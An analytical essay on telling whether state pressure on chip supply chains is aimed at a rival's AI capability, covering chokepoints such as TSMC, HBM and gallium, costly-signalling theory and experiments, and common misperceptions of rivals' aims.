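# Judging whether state pressure on chip supply chains is aimed at AI

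## What are chip chokepoints, and what does it mean to aim at AI through them?

A chokepoint is a step or material in a supply chain that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot replace quickly. The supply chain for advanced computer chips has several. Artificial intelligence depends on them because developers train and run AI systems on large numbers of specialised chips, and the processing power of those chips, called compute, limits what a developer can build. A state that controls a chokepoint, or can reach one with ships or missiles, can slow a rival's AI work. It can also use the same chokepoint to win a dispute over a border or a tariff, and the two acts may look identical from outside.

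Coercion is the use or threat of economic or military harm to change what another state does or can do. When a state coerces others through the chip trade, they have to guess its purpose to respond sensibly. A state that blocks chip shipments because it fears falling behind in AI might lift the blockade in return for an agreement on AI, but a state that blocks them because it wants an island probably will not. Guessing the purpose takes some knowledge of how chips are made and who controls the chokepoints. It also takes a clear idea of what "about AI" covers, since the phrase can mean several things.

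### How an AI chip comes to exist

The four largest designers of AI chips are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, and none of them owns a factory that makes the chips. Their engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software, most of which is sold by Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and a division of Germany's Siemens. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), an essay on whether supply chains prevent wars, traces design software and chip intellectual property to the United States, South Korea and Europe. Cutting off the software would delay the next generation of chips but would not stop factories from making chips they already have designs for.

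A fabrication plant, or fab, then has to put the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography machines do this by projecting a pattern of light onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, called photoresist. Finer patterns need light of shorter wavelength, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, makes EUV machines. Other lithography machines come from Japan as well as the Netherlands, according to Pham and Scholten, and Japan also supplies photoresists and speciality chemicals. ASML's monopoly covers only its EUV machines. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, put China's share of the machines ASML sold in 2025 at 33% by number, ahead of South Korea (25%), Taiwan (22%) and the United States (12%), because Chinese fabs still buy tools for older processes.

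Fabrication gets most of the public attention. A foundry is a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the largest by far is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5%, Samsung's at 5.9% and that of SMIC, China's largest foundry, at 5.4%. Those shares cover chips of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced processes and used for AI computing. TSMC's lead in those chips is probably larger. *AI Chip Components*, a data set from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, attributes the vast majority of the world's 3-nanometre (nm) capacity to TSMC. The nanometre figure names a generation of process and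 no longer measures any part of the chip.

TSMC's competitors Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), a survey of the foundry market. But those chips were for the two companies' own products, and making its own laptop or phone processors does not yet make a company a foundry that could take over Nvidia's orders at short notice. Meanwhile, TSMC's 5, 4 and 3 nm lines were fully booked, which TrendForce attributed to demand for AI processors.

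A processor is of little use without memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies (pieces cut from a wafer) and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three companies divide the market. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) gives their shares of HBM revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron, with rounding. Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean news report, describes an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, inferred from regional export statistics, that Samsung passed SK hynix in the third quarter with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Which of the two leads hardly matters to a government seeking leverage, since both are South Korean and together they hold about five-sixths of the market.

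The last step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), mounts processor dies and HBM stacks close together on a shared base so data can pass between them quickly. CoWoS has been in short supply for years. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes the shortage spreading upstream to production equipment and downstream to the materials that packaging plants use.

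The share of each input that goes to AI matters more for judging motives than who makes it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, which become processors. Phones, personal computers and networking gear use most of the rest. So a measure that cuts off HBM hurts almost nobody outside AI, while one that cuts off TSMC's wafers mostly affects phones and PCs, by volume. Epoch AI points out that AI firms can outbid other customers for logic capacity more easily than they can find extra HBM or packaging, so they might even come through a general wafer shortage better than others.

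### The materials underneath

Each of these steps uses little-known materials, and gallium is an extreme case of concentrated supply. China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026), and the United States has produced none since 1987. American imports of the metal came to only about $15 million in 2025. Gallium is used mainly in compound semiconductors for radar, telecoms equipment, lasers and LEDs, which are different products from the silicon logic at the heart of an AI chip. Even a 99% share of production doesn't guarantee that an export ban will cut off supply. China banned gallium exports to the United States from December 2024 until November 2025, yet American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, at a price about 30% higher. Between 2021 and 2024, Canada and Japan each shipped more gallium metal to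 the United States than China did, which suggests that much of it was already travelling through third countries.

Rare earths are a group of metals used most importantly in strong permanent magnets, which go into the motors of cars, wind turbines and precision machinery, including chipmaking tools. China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and makes almost 95% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports that China's share of refining, the step in between, fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 because of new American projects and higher Malaysian output. It projects a share of 70% by 2035 if planned plants open on time. Most of the dependence would therefore remain after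 a decade of investment, which illustrates what "cannot replace quickly" means in practice.

Helium comes from natural gas fields. Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, about a third, and the United States produced 81 million, according to Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*. Chipmakers need helium most when they etch a wafer, removing material to form the chip's features. They may etch a wafer hundreds of times, and fabs keep its temperature constant throughout by blowing helium across its back. Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium* adds that helium leaks out of any container, so stockpiles shrink, and that a fab needs months to approve a new supplier because the gas has to be so clean. But helium makes up less than 1% of the cost of a processed wafer, so chipmakers can pay much more for it, and in a shortage suppliers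 tend to serve them ahead of buyers such as party balloon sellers. Other gases have the same pattern on a smaller scale. For example, chipmaking takes about two-thirds of the krypton used in the United States, which imports 93% of its krypton.

A state has power over others in the chip supply chain when they have no substitute for what it supplies, and the value of the trade has little to do with it. Pham and Scholten make this argument and claim that the lack of substitutes also discourages conquest. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, an invader could seize the fabs and jump to the technological front. Because the fabs need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, they would soon stop working after an invasion. The argument is persuasive for an invader that wants to use the fabs, but much less so for one that wants its rival to go without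 chips, because that invader does not need the fabs to run afterwards.

### How states apply pressure

The mildest instrument is the export licence, which requires exporters to get permission before they ship a listed product. The government can grant, delay or refuse permission case by case. A licence rule can specify the product, the buyer and the use, and so can the stricter measures, which are outright bans and reviews of who the final user will be. Some rules also cover goods made abroad. In October 2025 China announced controls on foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese processing technology, but then suspended them. The number of mineral tariff codes under Chinese export control has tripled since 2023, by the IEA's count.

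Governments can also act directly on firms and shipments. They can take control of a foreign-owned chip company on their own soil, investigate a company they want to frighten, or have customs officers inspect every container from one country and let the cargo sit for weeks. Inspections suit a government that wants to pressure another country without admitting it, because it doesn't have to announce a policy, can blame the delays on paperwork, and can stop at any time.

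Other forms of pressure involve force or the threat of it. A coast guard can board ships bound for an island, a navy can blockade its ports, and air forces can strike fabs, power stations or data centres. Saboteurs can do similar damage with explosives or malicious code and leave the victim unsure who did it, or whether it was sabotage at all. Much of this falls short of open war, in what strategists call the gray zone. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. must counter China gray-zone pressure* (2026) reports a Stanford University scholar's warning that Taipei and Washington should prepare for a crisis that grows out of such pressure, not only for a full-scale conflict.

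These instruments differ in how precisely they can be targeted, which matters when judging a state's motives. A licence rule can restrict the memory that goes into AI chips and leave phone memory alone, so its wording is evidence of what its drafters wanted to restrict. A blockade stops food, fuel and chips together. If the blockaded island makes most of the world's AI chips, AI firms will suffer enormously, but that harm is almost no evidence of why the state imposed the blockade.

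### Four things "aimed at AI" can mean

People who say that an act of pressure is "really about AI" may mean any of four things, and they often switch between them within a single argument.

AI competition may be the cause of a measure, meaning the state would not have acted, or not at that time, if it had not been competing over AI. This claim is about the state's reasons, so it can be true even when the measure does not apply to chips.

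AI capability may be the target in the sense that officials designed the measure to restrict it. The evidence for this is which products and buyers the measure covers and where it sets technical thresholds. If a rule restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) above a certain speed and exempts the rest, readers can identify its target from the text.

A state may hurt an industry outside AI to win a concession on AI policy. For example, it may cut off magnets for carmakers to get another state to lift restrictions on AI chips.

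State pressure may also affect AI only as a side effect. When Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, it trapped Qatar's helium and so threatened chip production, but the closure can be explained without AI. A side effect is not an aim, however large the damage, so "aimed at AI" is best kept for actions whose cause, target or bargaining purpose is a rival's AI capability.

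In an invented case, Norland and Sudmark are quarrelling over fishing grounds. Norland makes nearly all the world's supply of a resin that chip-packaging plants need, and after two boats collide it bans resin exports to Sudmark. Its officials picked the resin from a list of forty goods because losing it would stop Sudmark's AI chip lines within a month. They promise to lift the ban as soon as Sudmark's patrol boats go home. AI is the target, but the fishing dispute is both the cause of the ban and the subject of the bargain. Two analysts who agreed on all these facts could still classify the ban differently, as an AI measure if they looked only at the product list or as a fisheries dispute if they looked only at the demand.

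Without the AI boom, restricting the resin would have put little pressure on Sudmark, and Norland would have chosen something else from the list. So the resin ban depended on AI, although the decision to punish Sudmark did not. It seems clearest to ask about cause when looking at the decision to coerce, and about target when looking at the choice of what to restrict. As AI makes chips more valuable, states will use chip chokepoints more often in disputes of every kind, so a rising number of such cases is weak evidence that states are fighting over AI.

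### The rival aims

There are several alternatives to an AI explanation, and in the Taiwan case the main ones are territory and sovereignty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) argues that Beijing wanted unification long before large language models existed and would want it regardless of the island's economic value. It adds that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. This is a useful caution, because the harm an action would do to its victim is a poor guide to what the actor wants.

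A state is seeking trade leverage when it imposes a restriction mainly to have something to trade away. Restrictions that governments suspend and reimpose as negotiations change fit this description. On 9 November 2026, China extended its waivers of recent rare-earth controls by two months, preserving part of a deal that followed a Trump–Xi summit, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Industrial policy, by contrast, is meant to benefit domestic industry. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Chinese regulators weighing a rule that would stop Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at overseas foundries, including TSMC. Such a rule would reduce the compute available to Chinese AI firms in the short run, and its likely purpose is to give domestic chipmakers customers. AI may well be the reason for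 the rule, but the rule isn't aimed at a rival's capability.

States often restrict minerals for ordinary reasons, and an AI explanation has to be weighed against these. One reason is scarcity. When the fighting in the Middle East disrupted sulphur supplies, China curbed its exports of sulphuric acid in May 2026, and several critical minerals became more expensive to process elsewhere. The curb could have been mistaken for an attack on Western supply chains. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has set a quota on cobalt exports, and Zimbabwe and Mozambique have restricted lithium and graphite, though none of the three is in a race for AI. Governments also act for domestic political reasons, such as wanting to look tough before a party congress or an election, or owing an industry a favour.

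Retaliation is harder to classify. Suppose one state restricts sales of AI chips and the other responds by restricting sales of a metal. Without AI competition neither restriction would exist, so in one sense AI caused both. But the second state might respond the same way to any hostile trade measure, even one on soybeans. It is more informative to count AI as the cause of the retaliation only if the second state acted out of concern for its AI position, or if that concern made it act more harshly than it does in other disputes. The natural comparison is with how it responded to earlier measures unrelated to AI.

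### Mixed motives and the comparison nobody can make

Real decisions seldom have one motive, and a single document can reflect several. A 2024 Chinese notice on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, bans exports to American military users and generally prohibits exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In November 2026 the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the general prohibition until 27 January 2027 but left the military ban in force, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The general prohibition looks like bargaining leverage and the military ban looks like a standing security policy, so neither description fits the whole notice.

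Different parts of a state can also support the same ban for different reasons. A commerce ministry may want a restriction it can trade away at the next summit, the armed forces may want to keep a rival short of chips permanently, and an industry ministry may want to help domestic producers. The leader who signs the ban may mainly want something to announce in a speech. The ban then has no single motive, but one can still ask which supporter could have got it through alone, and whether the others could have done so without that supporter.

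This is why the most useful single test is to ask whether the action would have happened without AI. The test works with mixed motives because AI doesn't have to be the only reason, or even the main one, as long as the decision would have been different without it. The answer can also be a probability. Suppose an analyst believes that a certain blockade has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and that the chance would be 8% without AI competition but with everything else the same. If the blockade happens, the probability that it would not have happened without AI competition is at least (10 − 8) / 10, or one in five. It is exactly one in five if AI competition never prevents a blockade. If the competition does prevent some, for instance because everyone's dependence on the island's chips makes war more expensive, it must cause more of the blockades that do happen for the overall chance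 to still be 10%, so the probability is higher than one in five.

The test is known to fail when two motives are each sufficient alone, because removing either one changes nothing. Suppose a government would have blockaded an island for the sake of sovereignty alone, and would also have done it just to cripple a rival's AI industry. The test implies that it acted for neither reason. In such cases it is more accurate to report that AI was a sufficient reason for the action but made no difference to whether it happened.

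The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe how the same year would have gone without AI. Analysts have to rely on comparisons, such as how the same state behaved before AI mattered or how it treats neighbours that make no chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' point about Beijing is a strong comparison of this kind, because Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than AI and so cannot have come from it. But that claim would explain a blockade in almost any year, so it does little to explain why one would come in a particular year. A fear about AI could help explain the timing.

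## What can a state's words and costly actions reveal about its aims?

To judge whether a fear about AI led a government to blockade an island, outsiders have only the government's announcements and actions to go on. Both can mislead, because a government that would gain from a false impression will try to create one. For about fifty years, economists and political scientists have studied when a receiver should still believe a message. Their main answer is that a message is credible when sending it requires a sacrifice that a sender who didn't mean it would not make.

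### Why a cost can make a message believable

The economist Michael Spence gave this idea its standard form in 1973, using job applicants. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, and every applicant will claim to be able. Suppose that a degree teaches nothing useful for the job, that earning it takes an able student effort worth 2 units of pay and a weaker student effort worth 6, and that employers pay graduates 4 units more. The able student would gain 2 and the weaker one would lose 2, so only the able student earns the degree, and employers are right to pay extra. The degree is informative only because it takes the two students different amounts of effort. If it took both of them effort worth 3, both would earn it and employers would learn nothing.

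Political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war* traces some wars to leaders knowing their own willingness to fight better than their rivals do and having reasons to exaggerate it. Since every government wants to look determined, its rivals discount its claims. A costly signal avoids this problem because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to accept the losses that sending it requires.

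Robert Jervis, another political scientist, drew a different distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), between signals and indices. A signal is a statement or gesture whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic protest, and a liar can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is behaviour that observers believe to be tied to the truth and hard to fake. A trade ministry's announcement that it is restricting memory chips for safety reasons is a signal. The list of products that its customs officers actually hold back at the port is closer to an index, since the officers need the right list for the measure to work. But an index is reliable only to the extent that the sender doesn't know observers are using it, or would find it expensive to tamper with. Once the ministry knows that foreign analysts study its customs lists, it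 can add a few decoys. Each decoy means losing some trade, so the list becomes less reliable but is still useful as evidence.

### Four ways to attach a cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make their messages costly. They can sink costs, which means giving up something at the start that they can't recover whatever happens. A government does this if it protests a rival's chip policy by ordering its own firms to abandon non-refundable deposits on the rival's memory chips. Leaders can also tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through. For example, a president might promise on television to stop gallium exports if the rival blacklists one more chip firm. The president loses nothing if the rival holds off. If the rival goes ahead and the president does nothing, voters and colleagues will think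 less of the president, a loss political scientists call an audience cost.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sunk costs and tied-hands costs differ in two respects. A state incurs sunk costs now, whatever it does later, but incurs tied-hands costs later and only if it backs down. That leaves two other combinations. Installment costs come later whatever the state does, as when a government commits itself to ten years of subsidies for a domestic maker of chip chemicals whose products cost more than imports. Reducible costs come now, but the state can recover some or all of them by carrying out its threat. For example, a state might buy a year's supply of memory chips before threatening to blockade the places that make them. The stockpile ties up a lot of money, and it is useful mainly if the state carries out the blockade and loses its own imports.

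Reducible costs help explain something that had puzzled Jervis: why governments often signal with gestures that cost little and don't improve their military position. When President Kennedy blockaded Cuba in 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. According to Quek, that report was one of three key pieces of intelligence that Khrushchev received just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Empty hospital beds make a war less costly for the side that has them, even though they don't help to win it. Because Khrushchev learned of the hospital orders from his own intelligence service, they were also something like an index.

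Real actions usually mix the four kinds of costly signal. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands. A quarantine of Taiwan, a limited blockade in which coast guards stop and inspect traffic while the navy stays in the background, would do more than that. Beijing would spend money on fuel and crews at once, commit itself to months of patrols, and stake its reputation on not giving up. If it had stockpiled chips first, it would already have paid part of the cost of a long crisis.

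### What the experiments found

Quek tested all four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online. They all read that Country X and Country Z were disputing a piece of territory and that X was threatening war unless Z withdrew. Each then read about one kind of cost that X bore for sending the threat, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran from costless to extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

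| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and tightly tied hands made the threat more believable, but low sunk costs and loosely tied hands did not. Fearon had suspected that a half-hearted signal might show a lack of resolve, and the ratings did dip slightly at a cost of 2, but the dips were small enough to be chance. The evidence that installment costs help is weak, since the difference in ratings between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 could also be chance. Only reducible costs raised the ratings at both steps, from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 10.

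These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the four mechanisms. A threat that costs X nothing is in substance the same threat in every row, yet its ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore shifted ratings by 1.34 points, more than a high sunk cost did (0.85). Ratings for reducible costs rise the most partly because they start lowest, and they finish level with those for tied hands. A safer conclusion is that most small costs have little effect on people's judgments. This matters for mineral bans. Sanctions can act as costly signals because the state that imposes them also loses trade, as Game Theory 101's teaching page *Costly Signaling* explains. But the gallium metal that the United States imports is worth very little, so banning that trade is weak evidence of resolve.

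People also seem to be better at sending costly signals than at reading them. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had participants play a game in which a sender threatened a receiver, who either stayed out or confronted the sender. Resolved senders, who would really fight, earned 10 points if the receiver stayed out and 4 if not, while bluffers earned 3 and 2. Any sender could add a costly signal to the threat by giving up 2 points. Bluffers would end up with at most 1 point if they did this and at least 2 if they didn't, so only resolved senders had any reason to do it.

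Resolved senders paid to make a threat more often than unresolved ones, by 30% to 11% in an online version and by 49% to 10% among students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Receivers mostly did not respond to whether a threat was costly. Online, 55% of them stayed out after a costly threat and 51% after a free one. The gap among the students was wider, 71% against 56%, but with only 96 decisions it could be chance. Most of the resolved senders online chose the free threat, so an analyst should not conclude from a low-cost action that a state doesn't care.

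Professional politicians may read signals better than this. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and found that both sunk costs and tied hands shaped how resolved a state looked to leaders and to the public. The sample was 89 current and former members, 64% of whom had served on the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, according to Kertzer (2019), in *Resolve in international politics*. Few experiments get so close to the people who make such judgements, though the crises were hypothetical and the sample was small. The politicians differed a good deal in how far they believed the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy accounted for the differences, rather than their military or political experience. Two ministers could therefore watch the same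 quarantine and disagree about how serious it was, even without the usual biases in reading a rival.

China's public threats are better evidence of its aims if an authoritarian government can tie its hands by making them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about an invented country that objected to an American military base. Respondents expected the country's people to punish a leader who made an empty threat, with approval 28.6 percentage points lower than for a leader who made no threat. They expected nearly the same punishment in a dictatorship as in a democracy. A threat also raised the share who thought an attack likely, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. But these were ordinary people judging a short story, and there is less support in the historical record for audience costs, the punishment leaders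 face for backing down. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

### How much a state cares, and why it cares

Participants in nearly all of these experiments are asked whether Country X will carry out its threats, not why it wants the territory. Most of the theory is also about resolve, meaning how much a state cares about getting its way, but an analyst who wants to know whether an action is aimed at AI needs to know the motive. A costly enough action can reveal resolve because resolve is a matter of degree, but motives differ in kind, and two states with quite different motives may be willing to take the same costly action.

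*Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers read an adversary's reassurances, comes closer to the question of motive by separating signals of resolve from signals that a state's intentions are benign or defensive. But learning that a state is hostile doesn't show whether it wants an island or wants its rival to run short of compute.

An action distinguishes between two motives only if it would be worthwhile for a state with one motive but not for a state with the other. Suppose China wants either to unify with Taiwan or to deny compute to the United States. It is considering a broad quarantine that stops all traffic to and from the island, or a narrow one that stops only outgoing AI servers and incoming advanced memory for the packaging plants. The numbers are invented, and either quarantine subtracts 5 from the benefit to China.

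| Quarantine | Worth to a state seeking unification | Worth to a state seeking to deny compute |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10 (net gain of 5) | 8 (net gain of 3) |
| Narrow | 2 (net loss of 3) | 7 (net gain of 2) |

The broad quarantine would be worth doing for a state seeking unification, because it puts the whole population under pressure, and for a state targeting the chips, because it stops them too. Seeing it therefore doesn't help an analyst tell which state is acting. The narrow quarantine lets food and fuel through, so it is nearly useless for forcing the island to submit. It achieves most of what a state targeting the chips wants, and only that state would find it worth doing.

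If the state seeking to deny compute could choose freely between the two quarantines, it would choose the broad one, because a gain of 3 beats a gain of 2. A narrow quarantine would be strong evidence of the compute motive, but it wouldn't happen, and its absence would be no evidence against that motive. However, the broad quarantine would probably cost more, since cutting off food and fuel to some 23 million people is more likely to bring in the US Navy. Suppose it costs 7 and the narrow one still costs 5. The state seeking unification then gains 3 from the broad quarantine and would lose 3 on the narrow one, while the state seeking to deny compute gains 1 from the broad one and 2 from the narrow one. The two states now choose differently, so either quarantine is evidence of the state's aim, and the broad one points to unification. To interpret what a state did, an analyst has to know what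 else it could have done and what each option would have cost.

A costly action shows that a state valued the result more than the cost, but it doesn't reveal the motive by itself. Suppose the broad quarantine costs 9, and a state seeking unification values the result at 10 while a state seeking compute values it at 8. Only the state seeking unification would go ahead. If the two values were swapped, the same quarantine would point to compute.

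Ruling out one motive also doesn't rule out the others. A third state, with no interest in the island and little in AI, might want tariff relief and value the narrow quarantine at 6 because it hurts some of the richest and best-connected companies in the United States. That state would also go ahead. The narrow quarantine would still show that AI capability was the target, but the reason for the coercion could be a tariff, just as Norland's was a fishing dispute.

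A state's motives can also change while it is applying pressure. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI, that the standard models treat a state's type (its hidden preferences) as fixed, although leaders are replaced and change their minds. A quarantine that starts over an election in Taipei could continue because officials in Beijing have noticed its effect on American data centres.

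Real actions can reveal more about a state's motive than the sunk costs in the models, because states prefer useful spending. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk costs in the mainstream literature on international relations and found almost no clear-cut cases. States prefer to spend money on things that improve their chances of winning a war or cover some of its costs in advance. That is a problem for the theory of sunk costs, but it helps in judging motive, because what a purchase is useful for is evidence of what the state wants. Landing ships help a state take an island but are wasted if it only wants to stop chip shipments. A stockpile of chips is less informative, since a state would want one before any conflict that might cut off its imports.

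### Why states hide their aims and sometimes overstate them

In July 2016 South Korea and the United States announced that they would station THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American missile defence system, in South Korea to protect it against North Korean missiles. China objected that the system's radar could see into its territory. Over the following months Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and Korean pop concerts in China were cancelled. Lotte, the conglomerate that had given up a golf course for the site, had to close dozens of its Chinese supermarkets after inspectors found fire-safety violations. Beijing never announced any sanctions, and its officials denied ordering them.

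Researchers call such measures informal sanctions. They appeal to governments for the same reasons as slow customs inspections, and they are also hard to challenge under trade rules because there is no published order. But deniability makes them a weaker signal, because a leader who denies that a boycott exists has not publicly committed to continuing it.

Beijing complained publicly about the radar and denied only that the complaint was linked to the closed shops. It had to leave its aim visible because South Korea could not give way without knowing what China wanted. A state that wants a concession has to let its target know what the concession is, at least in private, whereas a state that simply wants its rival to have fewer chips has no need to demand anything. So if customs inspections hold up chip cargoes for months and no demand becomes known, that is some evidence that the state is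 trying to deny its rival chips rather than to bargain, although outsiders may just not have heard about the demand.

China probably put pressure on industries where South Korea would suffer more than China did. It largely spared South Korean memory chips, which its own electronics makers needed, and South Korean exports to China grew in 2017. This explanation is more likely than that Beijing didn't care very much, or that chips played no part in its thinking. In October 2017 the two governments agreed to repair relations, and the pressure eased. The THAAD battery stayed where it was, but Seoul had said that it would not accept more batteries, join an American-led missile defence network or enter a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan. Beijing may have cared about the alliances more than the radar all along, or it may have settled for what it could get, so its motive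 is still open to argument even though it complained publicly and the dispute is over.

A state worried about AI would have further reasons to keep quiet. Admitting the worry would confirm the rival's lead and show it where to retaliate. It could also persuade the rival's allies to join the retaliation and its legislature to pay for new factories. Sovereignty, product safety and environmental protection are more respectable explanations for the pressure.

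Governments overstate their aims too. A state may bluff, claiming to care more about a restriction than it does so that it can get more in return for lifting it. It may also exaggerate one particular motive. World Trade Organization rules contain an exception for national security, so a government that wants to protect its own chipmakers has a reason to describe its trade restrictions as defence policy. Talk of an AI race can also help a government win funding from a legislature that would not pay for an ordinary subsidy.

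### What an official statement of purpose is worth

How much a statement reveals about a state's aims depends on how likely states with different aims would be to make it. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose Beijing declares that a quarantine is about sovereignty. A state that wanted unification would say so perhaps 95% of the time. A state that wanted to deny compute might say the same 80% of the time, because sovereignty is the better excuse. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, so an analyst who thought the two motives equally likely beforehand should raise the probability of unification only slightly, from 50% to about 54%.

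Suppose an official says that the quarantine is meant to slow American AI. A state seeking unification might say that 3% of the time, as a boast or a bargaining move, while a state seeking to deny compute might admit it 15% of the time. The ratio is 5 in favour of the compute motive, so an analyst who gave that motive a 50% chance should raise it to about 83%. The admission counts for more because it is awkward to make. It would be much weaker evidence if the official were seeking a bigger AI budget at the time.

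Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, builds on work in economics showing that even when lying carries no direct penalty, talks covering several issues can reveal information that talks on a single issue could not. The intuition is that a state with two requests gains from saying honestly which it wants more. Suppose Washington is willing either to cut arms sales to Taiwan or to relax its controls on AI chips, but not both. If Beijing wants the chips more but talks only about arms sales, it risks getting the arms deal, so it has a reason to steer the talks towards chips, even if its speeches are about something else.

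A demand usually deserves more weight than an explanation, because a demand can be met, while an explanation commits a government to nothing. If Beijing says publicly that it will end the quarantine when a certain arms sale is cancelled, it becomes somewhat harder for Beijing to continue after the cancellation, and Washington can test the demand by cancelling the sale. If the ships then go home, the stated purpose was probably a large part of the real one. If they stay and Beijing sets a new condition, the first demand was either a pretext or an opening bid, and analysts should look again at which cargoes the coast guard has been stopping.

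## Why do analysts misread a rival's aims?

Two analysts can study the same list of stopped cargoes and reach opposite conclusions about why the coast guard stopped them. Sometimes one of them has been deceived, but people also misread rivals who aren't trying to fool them, and their errors tend to follow the same few patterns. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) lists fourteen such tendencies among governments, drawing on psychology experiments and diplomatic history. Jervis expanded on the subject in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

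### Seeing a plan, and seeing oneself as its target

One of Jervis's hypotheses is that governments see each other as more centralised and disciplined than they are. Officials know how much quarrelling and confusion goes into their own policies, but they see only the result of another country's, and the simplest assumption is that somebody designed it. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each capital tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy, so both grew more suspicious.

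The same thing could easily happen with chips. Suppose a new inspector at one Chinese port reads the rules strictly and holds up memory chips for a month. A foreign analyst who assumes Beijing ordered the delay will look for its strategic purpose, and will probably find one. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), written for CIA analysts, warns that people who expect a central plan also misread inconsistency. If one ministry loosens a restriction while another tightens it, they suspect deliberate deception, when the two ministries may just disagree.

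People find patterns in chance events. Heuer's example is wartime London, where residents developed theories about where German bombs were falling and used them to decide where to live and when to shelter. Postwar analysis showed that the hits were distributed almost at random. Two export restrictions and a customs raid in the same week can look like a campaign even if three offices acted independently.

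Victims also tend to believe they were harmed on purpose. According to Heuer, this happens because people infer a rival's goals from the effects of its actions, and they know the effects on themselves best. An American AI company that loses its supply of high-bandwidth memory learns within days how the loss will affect it, but may never learn that the same measure stopped chips for washing machines, or that it followed a fishing dispute. Jervis suspected that people find it even harder to accept that an issue vital to them may matter little to the other side, which may be playing "an entirely different game".

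### Fitting the evidence to the belief

The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and some at first mistook them for normal cards. Once they had correctly identified one odd card, they spotted others much faster. Jervis argued that decision-makers likewise notice what they expect in information about other states, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident in their theory.

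Jervis thought that people should hold on to well-supported theories, but that they usually hold on too long. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved. He thought this was unreasonable, so he crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other. The object was the planet Neptune. But most odd readings are errors, and an astronomer who revised his model of the solar system after each one would make no progress.

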